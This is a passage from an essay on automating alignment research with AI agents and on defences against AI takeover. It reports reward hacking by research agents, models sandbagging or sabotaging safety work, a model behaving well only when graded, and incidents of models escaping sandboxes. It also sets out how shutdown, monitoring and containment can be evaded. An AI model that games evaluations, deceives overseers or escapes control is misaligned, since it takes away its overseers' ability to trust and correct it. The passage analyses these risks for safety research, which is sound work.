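In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a broader task. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, out of small open models. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI read their code before it ran. Each test was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero overall.

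For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AIs closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the AIs, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

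The checks are more impressive than the contest results. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

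In the part of the study that comes close to the safety loop, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, against 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The best-performing dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success. Kutasov's team found with blackmail that a model can do very well on the test it trained for and still misbehave elsewhere.

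### Open-ended research

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, neither chosen as a test of alignment research. It gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

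The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and treated the failures as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of designing a better experiment, and they left more than half their money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

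Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have come out since. Still, adding caveats to a bad experiment is a worrying habit in an AI that people might ask to judge whether its successor is safe.

Studies have reached different but compatible findings on how much human guidance helps. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, but in that study people had already chosen what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new benchmarks, where choosing what to measure is the task, and found that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which AIs improve the numbers while people decide which numbers matter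 and whether a technique will still work on smarter models.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds the easily overlooked category of direct work on making a particular AI more aligned, such as work on Sonnet 5's training data. Subtle misalignment may do more damage in this work than in research, because flawed training data goes straight into the next model, whereas another team can repeat a flawed experiment before anyone relies on it.

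### Handover just above the minimum

*Handover* means letting AIs do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and managing the remaining risks. Carlsmith separates it from an earlier goal, the *alignment MVP* (for "minimum viable product"), which is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP. People might still check an alignment MVP's work, but after handover their checks no longer contribute much to safety.

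In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt explains how he would hand decisions over to AIs. He expects people to become too slow to make every decision, and methods of controlling untrustworthy AIs to fail once the AIs are capable enough. If there is no way to gain more time, he thinks handover is probably the best option left. He thinks the AIs used should be only slightly more capable than the job requires.

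His main reason is that weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. People also have a better chance of keeping them under control during testing, and theft or misuse would do less harm. Greenblatt thinks AIs at the level of top experts would be fast enough, even though smarter AIs would work faster. Suppose people need six months to prepare a safe handover, and the AIs then have two years' worth of research to do. AIs working at 20 times human speed would finish the research in about five weeks, and AIs working at 500 times human speed in about a day and a half. Using the smarter AIs would therefore cut the total time only from about seven months to six. The expert-level AIs can also study whether to hand over to smarter ones.

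These AIs would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation is good enough to make the next one more aligned and wiser. If each generation passed on 80 percent of its faults, about a tenth would remain after ten generations, whereas faults that grew 20 percent worse each time would end up about six times as bad. Nobody knows how good the first generation has to be for the faults to shrink, and Greenblatt is only fairly confident that such a basin exists.

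He guesses that AIs given a good start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, even if their lead over other dangers were only about a month. Getting that good start is most of the difficulty. The post largely assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately, and describes a rushed handover as hugely risky. People could begin by handing over only some tasks and keeping others, such as strategic decisions, for themselves.

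The minimum capability needed might also be dangerously high. Safety research involves areas with little data, so the AIs may need to match top experts at learning from a few examples. An AI with this ability might become far superhuman just by learning from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt tentatively thinks AIs could do the research without it.

### Three ways the plan could fail

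One of Carlsmith's three core objections to using AI labour for safety is that people can't judge the work well enough to get what they need. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), argues that this could lead to catastrophe even if no AI is scheming. Its example is an AI that writes ten papers, all relying on the same theory of how AIs behave, and each giving evidence that the AI's successor isn't scheming.

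A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose people start with a 20 percent suspicion that the successor is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the suspicion to about 0.02 percent. But suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the theory they all rely on is wrong, in which case the results would be the same whether or not the successor was scheming. The suspicion should then be about 2.5 percent, roughly a hundred times higher, even if every experiment was done correctly.

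Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI also share their training. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns of the same project converged on the same strategies and failures. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers also tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Some of these might be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Other sciences correct such errors through later work, but in alignment research the correction might come only after a company has released a misaligned AI.

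Carlsmith replies that many industries need to check AI work that is hard to judge, so there will be a lot of money in solving the problem. People also only have to judge research at the level of top human experts to begin with. This is fairly convincing for experiments, but less so for an overall verdict that a new AI is safe, since businesses mostly learn from failures they survive.

The second objection is sabotage. A scheming AI could do honest work on capability but secretly spoil the safety research, for instance by choosing an experiment that was bound to miss scheming in its successor, or by holding back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do this research may not be schemers, particularly if they work on short tasks and have no long-term goals. If they are, people might still get useful experiments from them by checking every result thoroughly, though he finds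 the idea frightening and would want it to be temporary. The low rate of cheating that Chen and colleagues found is not very reassuring here, because their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The third objection is that any AI able to help is also able to take over. An AI that can secure the world's software must be able to find flaws in it, and could exploit them instead. Alignment research may carry more of this risk than most science, because it can involve human psychology, computer security and the ways AIs get past their overseers. If this objection is right, no AI can be capable enough to do the most important work yet too weak to take over.

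### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

One critic developed the third objection at length in an exchange with Greenblatt on LessWrong. Greenblatt had given the example of AIs that beat top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. The critic argued that AIs with that much skill might already be able to take over the world, given how fast they run and how many copies there are.

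The critic then argued that such AIs would notice their own misalignment. Human instructions often conflict or leave gaps, and an AI can't stop to ask about each one. An AI told to be candid with customers and also to protect its employer's secrets has to work out what people really want. An AI that is good at reconciling other people's aims would probably be good at examining its own, especially after the equivalent of years spent studying what drives AIs. It would find that it wanted something different from its developers, and wonder why it should help them. Even if some level of capability avoided all this, the critic thought the range would be too narrow for current tools to hit reliably, and that companies would pass it in the race for better AI.

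Greenblatt agreed that AIs this capable would understand their own motives, and that AIs trusted to do all safety research could take over almost by definition. But he distinguished two uses of AI that the critic had treated as one. Weaker AIs, even if misaligned, could do helpful work under supervision. AIs entrusted with all the research would have to be aligned, and then their understanding of their own motives would do no harm. He asked why the critic assumed their aims would be bad.

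The critic answered that the plan itself assumes it, because people who knew how to build a powerful AI without bad aims would not need an AI to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt replied that the unsolved problem is aligning wildly superhuman AIs, and that aligning one barely good enough to take over the research might be much easier.

By this point they meant different things by "alignment". The critic meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after thinking hard about them. Aligning even a weak AI in this sense would take such a deep understanding that most of it would carry over to superintelligence, and partial success would make capable AIs hardly any safer until it was very nearly complete. Greenblatt's much less demanding version required AIs to avoid scheming, accept correction, and really try to do what people intended on work that people can't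 check.

Greenblatt's argument about self-knowledge is the stronger one. Civil servants often know that they disagree with a minister and still give honest advice, and an AI could likewise notice that its aims differ from its developers' without wanting to seize power. But the standard he sets in the Redwood post is still high, because the AIs must stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work while they learn more about themselves and their situation. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied would be a poor candidate, because it behaved well mainly when it expected a grader to reward it. None of the 2026 experiments tested anything like decades of unsupervised work.

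Their views on the behaviour of companies were closer than they seemed. Greenblatt claimed only that more effort would considerably reduce the risk. He did not claim that the default path was safe, or even that a large effort by the leading company would make it safe.

Using AI labour could also fail even if the AIs never rebel. One commenter compared alignment to an excavation that may be sand all the way down or may hit bedrock. Large numbers of AIs with ordinary research ability would get through the sand quickly, but they might make no progress on bedrock, meaning a problem that needs a breakthrough of genius.

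As Carlsmith understands them, MIRI's leaders think that people will need to become smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, before they can solve alignment, and that AI development should pause until then. Carlsmith supports careful work on making people smarter, but doubts that people can sustain a pause that long. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

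### Barak's doubt about the order of events

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, January 2025), Barak describes a plan in which a company builds an expert AI researcher, uses it to solve alignment, and only then releases powerful AI. He thinks AI should help with safety research, but he doubts that events will happen in that order. He expects no clear gap between the first step and the last, because AI becomes good at some things long before others and many companies in many countries are putting it to use. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he expects AI to be doing work already where mistakes could cause enormous harm.

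He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem. Like computer security, AI safety will need many layers of defence, and people have to build some of them early. An AI that finds software flaws is not much use without a secure way to send out the repairs. Even good advice spreads slowly. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

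Events since then mostly support Barak. In the summer of 2026, agents could break into a government data portal, but those Kirgis and colleagues tested could not write an acceptable research paper. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on finishing the safety research before powerful agents are widely used. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith's two loops, which can run while companies release one model after another, as long as safety keeps up with each model.

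Barak would therefore devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety at all times, instead of saving the effort for a special period. Safety work would then grow automatically as AI labour grows, but that might not be enough. Greenblatt measures the effort needed to keep AIs trustworthy as a "tax", a proportion of the effort that goes into making them more capable, and thinks it could be anything from negligible to more than tenfold. A company that puts 20 percent of its research effort into safety and the rest into capabilities can meet a tax of 25 percent. A tenfold tax would require it to put 91 percent into safety.

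## Defences that work only while AI can still be stopped

Safety research takes time, even when AIs do most of it, and people have that time only while they can stop an AI that turns against them. Countermeasures such as computer security and vaccines can extend this period, but none is likely to work against an AI far more capable than the people and tools defending against it.

### A test for middle-regime measures

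A safety measure belongs to the middle regime if it does most of its good against a misaligned AI that might win if it tried to take over, rather than against one that poses no threat or one that would win regardless. Alignment, by contrast, would be most valuable in an AI that nobody could stop.

Suppose a set of defences divides an AI's odds of winning by ten. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an AI with a 50 percent chance of winning has odds of 1. The defences cut its odds to 0.1, which is about a 9 percent chance.

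| AI's chance of winning without the defences | With the defences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 points |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
| 34% | 5% | 29 points |
| 76% | 24% | 52 points |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points |

The defences make little difference against the weakest and strongest AIs. Between those extremes they reduce the chance of a takeover, and they also raise the takeover threshold, the capability an AI needs for a realistic chance of taking over. If a 5 percent chance counts as realistic, an AI only reaches the threshold when it is capable enough that it would have a 34 percent chance without the defences. Real defences would probably do even worse in the bottom row, because an AI that strong could look for ways round them.

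Here is the same comparison for five real measures:

| Measure | Against an AI that poses no threat | Against an AI that might win | Against an AI that would win regardless | Does it pay off elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Little | Makes it harder to escape or seize other computers | Little, since the AI could find flaws nobody else knew of | Yes, against criminals and spies |
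| Disease surveillance and vaccines | None | Make an engineered pandemic less damaging | Little, since the AI could release many diseases or use another weapon | Yes, against human attackers and natural outbreaks |
| Tracking large computing clusters | None | Limits where an escaped AI can run many copies | Little, once the AI needs few chips or makes its own | Partly, for export controls and checking international agreements |
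| Emergency shutdown | Little | Can end an attempt before the AI has copies elsewhere | None, since the AI would act only when the switch no longer mattered | Partly, against ordinary malfunctions |
| Finding and removing a rogue AI | Little | Can shrink its population faster than it grows | None | Partly, against other malicious software |

Computer security and biodefence would be worth paying for even if no AI ever tried to take over. The case for shutdown systems and removal plans depends much more on people having enough time to use them while AI is dangerous but can still be stopped.

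### Computer security

Carlsmith's list of ways to harden the world against rogue AIs begins with computer security, which makes it harder for an AI to copy itself off its developer's servers or break into other people's computers to run more copies there. Many takeover plans need one of these steps early, so blocking them raises the takeover threshold. Carlsmith thinks AIs could radically improve the world's security if they could *formally verify* enough code, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and it would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

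The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when this kind of defence failed. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the main model involved was an internal one about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents wrote files to a service that OpenAI used to fetch software components, left messages there for other agents that should have been isolated from them, and reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

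Ordinary security would probably stop working around OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attack. Formally verified systems might work for longer, but a single overlooked service can make the whole defence fail much sooner, as happened in July.

Better security could also undermine some proposals for preventing a reckless race. Carlsmith notes that these proposals rely on rival powers being able to sabotage each other's AI projects with cyber attacks. If every project became very hard to hack, governments that wanted to stop a dangerous one might have only more violent options left.

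### Disease surveillance and vaccines

An engineered pandemic could kill enough people, or disrupt enough governments, to make a takeover much easier. Carlsmith suggests using AI to develop quick tests, vaccines, protective equipment and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

Early detection helps so much because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner will have infected only 1/32 as many people (2⁵ = 32). To do the same damage, an AI would then need a disease that spreads unnoticed for longer, or a way to release it in many places at once. Either takes more skill and more help in the physical world, so biodefence raises the takeover threshold.

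Pandemic preparedness can also weaken an AI's threats. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations has good reason not to release a pandemic, but it might blackmail governments by threatening to. Governments could refuse more easily if they had good tests and stocks of protective equipment.

Vaccines would probably fail first as AI improved, because people have to identify a disease before they can make a vaccine against it, and an AI might release several diseases at once. Screening orders for synthetic DNA has a similar weakness, since a list of known pathogens may not include a new one. Masks, clean air and far-UVC light should stay useful for longer because they work even when nobody knows what the disease is, but they would do nothing against an AI that chose a different weapon.

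Of these measures, biodefence has the largest benefits outside the middle regime. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. This doesn't show that AI can create a virus that is dangerous to people, but a terrorist group with a capable and obedient AI could become a serious threat well before any AI could take over.

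### Tracking large computing clusters

An escaped AI needs hardware to run on. Governments could record who owns the most powerful AI chips, track shipments to catch smuggling, and require chips to report their location. They would then know which buildings could host a large number of AIs, and whom to call if one of those buildings had to be switched off.

As a rough calculation, suppose governments closely watch every site with more than 1,000 chips, and an AI tries to run a million hidden copies of itself. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ could run ten copies, so the AI would need 100,000 chips, spread over at least 100 smaller sites. If each site carried a 2 percent chance of exposing it, its chance of staying hidden would be about 13 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰).

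If AIs needed a tenth as much computing power to run, ten sites would be enough and the chance of staying hidden would rise to 82 percent. So the measure becomes less useful as AI gets more efficient, even if the AI gets no better at hiding. Governments could lower the limit from 1,000 chips to 100, but they would then have to watch many more sites, most of them doing nothing unusual.

Tracking hardware also doesn't reveal what the hardware is being used for. For example, an AI that secretly takes over part of its developer's cluster is already on a registered site. Carlsmith's list includes monitoring mechanisms on the chips, which might help if people can make them hard to tamper with.

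### Emergency shutdown

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after the July break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During training the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier models now train without an internet connection, and that teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so staff can find the gaps.

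A central stop system backs this up. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The halt takes effect in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. Most of the delay comes from the system briefly storing recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself goes down, the models stop as well, so an AI would gain nothing by crashing it.

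Detecting a problem and deciding to act can take far longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that staff took about two and a half hours more to halt the run by hand.

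Even if that person had ordered a halt at once and the model had stopped 35 seconds later, it could have been active for more than 18 minutes. In that time, an AI thinking at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as a human does in about 15 hours. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so future alerts may come later or not at all.

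Control Room can't stop a copy of the AI on somebody else's computers, whether the AI escaped or a thief stole it, and it can't control other companies' models. OpenAI describes Control Room as a system for research. Once staff use a model in their everyday work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaving a hidden program on another server.

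A person or an automatic monitor also has to use the switch. An AI that has aroused no suspicion will keep running, and so may one that earns its owner a billion dollars a month. An AI might persuade staff that an alert was false. The manipulation-detection tools on Carlsmith's list could help, but only if staff trusted them more than they trusted an AI that seemed like a colleague and had been right for a year.

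The possibility of shutdown raises the level of capability an AI needs to take over, because the AI must either finish the slow, visible steps before anyone reacts or hide them. Shutdown stops working once an AI can copy itself to computers outside its operators' control before they switch it off. That might take far less skill than defeating humanity afterwards, so emergency shutdown could be among the first of these defences to fail.

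In the US, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats.

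The bill would fill a gap by letting someone outside the company order a halt. Its definition is broad enough to cover the July break-in, but it might not cover an AI that was helping its developer seize power. If a copy has already escaped, a legal order has no more effect on it than the company's own switch.

### Finding and removing an escaped AI

An AI is much harder to stop once it has spread across the world's computers than while it runs only on one company's. Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, as Vox points out. A rogue AI could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to, and stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

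In a November 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One was to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled the electronics below. Another was to shut down the global internet. The last was to deploy *tool AI*, meaning specialised AIs built to fight the rogue one.

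None of these options looks good. iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of the paper, reports that the nuclear option could provoke nuclear retaliation, that the internet can't be shut down from any central point, and that AIs sent to fight a rogue AI could also get out of control. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, he thinks the world is unprepared for a malicious AI on this scale.

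A government might also act too late, because none would black out whole countries unless it was nearly certain that the AI was about to win. By then, the AI might have hardened servers or hostages. But Vermeer looked only at options that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Smaller measures would usually come first, such as disconnecting one hosting company's servers, cancelling stolen passwords, or asking cloud providers to check who is renting their chips.

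Those smaller measures don't have to find every copy at once, which would be almost impossible. If an AI had 1,000 copies and people had a 99 percent chance of finding each, they would still miss about ten. Success depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody finds it, just as an epidemic depends on how many people each patient infects. If each copy makes two more before it is found, the population doubles every round, but if it makes half a copy on average, 1,000 copies shrink to about one after ten rounds. Better computer security and closer tracking of chips both lower this number, so they make removal easier as well as escape harder.

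Removal would stop working once an AI could spread faster than people could find it. It would also stop working, even if people knew where the AI was, once the AI had made itself part of a system they were unwilling to switch off, such as a country's payment system.

People also have to agree on what they are fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. Knowing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape how the United States dealt with other countries.

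If American officials mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese operation, they might retaliate against a government whose help they needed to switch off servers in China. A rogue AI would have good reason to plant evidence implicating China. Companies could make such a mistake less likely by keeping records of their models' activity where the models can't alter them, and governments could agree in advance how to share those records with rivals.

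### Whether these defences breed false confidence

Defences that work for years and then fail might leave a company worse off than if it had had no defences and been more cautious. In the example at the start of this section, defences reduce the chance of a company's AI taking over from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Suppose the company then feels so safe that it builds a much more capable AI, which would have a 34 percent chance of taking over without the defences. The risk is back at 5 percent if the defences still work, and 34 percent if they don't work against the new AI.

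Carlsmith has a related worry that the idea of using AI for safety in general might make people complacent about how much work they still have to do themselves. He also worries that even well-behaved AIs could make matters worse if people came to depend on them and understood less and less of what the AIs were doing. This could easily happen with defences, since AIs would probably also be writing the security software and watching for rogue AIs.

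More hopefully, hardening might never have to fail. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If this worked, it would, unlike alignment, also keep people safe from an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a criminal, a rogue state or a power-hungry company, and could even let them tolerate models that anyone can download. But defenders would have to anticipate attacks by something far better at finding them, and Carlsmith expects, though not with certainty, that at some point people will also need AIs that don't want to take over.

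The better argument for these measures is that they gain time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose RAND's "rideout" strategy for the United States. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI and to keep as many options open as possible. The strategy is meant to be useful whatever course AI takes, and it doesn't try to win the AI race or slow it down.

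The time is valuable only if people use it, for example to do safety research or make deals with AIs. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, and it called the episode a "warning shot". It paused some training in August and again in September, so the failed defence made it more cautious, at least for a while. But its stricter rules had been in place for a month when the September shutdown failed.

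Companies could limit false confidence by saying in advance when they will stop relying on each defence. OpenAI has tried something similar. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), its policy was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra, it paused parts of the work and tightened its rules, but Axios reported that it still intended to release the model. This may have been consistent with the policy, but it also shows how easily a company already close to the limit can turn a promise to stop into a list of extra precautions.

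On balance, the objection doesn't justify going without these defences, though it is a reason to be careful about what people infer from them. It applies most to shutdown systems, which companies can point to as proof that they are in control. Regular drills would help with this problem. A company could stage an escape without telling the staff on duty, measure how long they took to stop it, and publish the result. The objection is weakest for biodefence, since better hospital masks, for example, would lead few AI companies to train a more dangerous model.

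## How long the window may last and what would lengthen it

Better defences raise the level of AI that people can still stop, but the time this gains depends on how fast AI is improving when it reaches that level. To turn a range of capability into a length of time, divide its width by the speed of progress. If the speed changes along the way, do this for each stretch and add up the results. If capability c rises at speed v(c), the time is

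T = ∫ dc / v(c),

taken from the bottom of the range to the top.

On the earlier invented scale, suppose the usefulness threshold is at 60 and the takeover threshold at 85. At 2 points a month, AI crosses those 25 points in 12.5 months. But AIs in this range can speed up AI research. If the rate quadruples to 8 points a month from 70 onwards, AI crosses the first 10 points in 5 months and the other 15 in less than 2, so the window lasts about 7 months.

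| Change | Steady progress | Progress quadruples from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Better defences raise the takeover threshold to 95 | 17.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Weaker AIs become useful, so the usefulness threshold falls to 50 | 17.5 months | 11.9 months |
| Developers limit progress to 4 points a month | No effect | 8.8 months |
| Developers pause for six months | 18.5 months | 12.9 months |

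When progress speeds up, extending the range by ten points adds five months at the bottom and about five weeks at the top. Learning to get good safety work out of weaker AIs may therefore gain more time than further hardening, though the AIs helping during that time would be less capable.

A short window does less harm if AI also speeds up safety research. Two months at four times the old pace would produce eight months' worth of research. But parliaments, treaty negotiations and vaccine factories will not run four times faster, so a short window does the most harm to plans that depend on them.

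### A model of a software intelligence explosion

The fourfold jump in the example is arbitrary. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much faster progress might become. A *software intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress caused by AI improving AI algorithms and data, without more hardware.

Their model starts when a company deploys an AI that can do all of its AI research. They define this as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They assume the company's hardware stays the same from then on. The AIs improve the software, which makes them more productive, and they then improve it again.

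The outcome depends mainly on three quantities. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as the AIs take over the research. The second, called r in the model, is how many times software doubles when the total effort put into improving it doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, since no algorithm can make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist.

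| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling in quality every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. Each doubling then multiplies the time to the next by

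2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p, about 0.3, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the limited number of chips. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. With r at 0.6, it takes 15 percent more. The model also lowers r steadily as software nears its limit. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows down after that.

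The model runs many times with values drawn from these ranges. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years do. The chance that at least three years of progress happen within four months is about 40 percent, and for at least ten years it is about 10 percent. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3.

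These are years of overall progress, and half of that progress has recently come from extra computing power. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of progress at its usual rate to produce three years of overall progress, so an eightfold speed-up lasting a year would be enough. Making ten years of overall progress in one year would take an average twentyfold speed-up, which would probably require r to stay high and the limit to be far away.

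If the takeover threshold lies three years of ordinary progress beyond full research automation, AI would have about a 60 percent chance of reaching it within a year of that automation. This estimate assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new AIs are safe.

### Guesses and bottlenecks

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Their estimate of r shows why. They start with 1.4, the value suggested by data on image-recognition programs. They double this because better software makes AIs more capable as well as cheaper to run, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. They lower it to 3 and then 1.7 because hardware stays fixed, and finally to 1.2 because good ideas may run out. Without the doubling, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

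The distance to the limit is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate research will need between a hundred and a million times as much training computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guess how far a learner could improve on the human brain, for example with better data or without the physical constraints of biology. The total gain would far exceed any researchers have measured so far.

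The main objection to the model's structure is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had 900 times the labour but no extra chips, most of its AIs might be waiting to run experiments. The model partly allows for this by treating labour and experiments as equally important, but it assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. If that stops being true, the explosion could end early. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that the explosion would outlast one tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace.

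Some evidence suggests that the computing bottleneck is not so tight. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. But they were guessing about working conditions they had not tried, and their guess is little help in predicting what happens when labour grows 900-fold.

Other simplifications bias the results in both directions. A real company would keep buying chips, which would make progress faster. But weaker AIs would already have found many of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for the AIs that automate the research. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions held both when they modelled a gradual build-up and when they assumed the company has to retrain each new model from scratch. The sceptics' case therefore depends mostly on the bottleneck, and experience with automated research will test it fairly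 soon.

### A year of changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project makes more specific forecasts, with dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, follows AI through several milestones:

- An *automated coder* can replace all of a leading AI project's programmers.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the project's research, including choosing which experiments to run.
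- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- A *superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland expects an automated coder around 2032, then a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year and 60% within three | A new model of how AI speeds up research |
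| April 2026 | An automated coder by mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, but less chance of a very fast takeoff | Estimates of how much AI helps programmers, and an allowance for training time |
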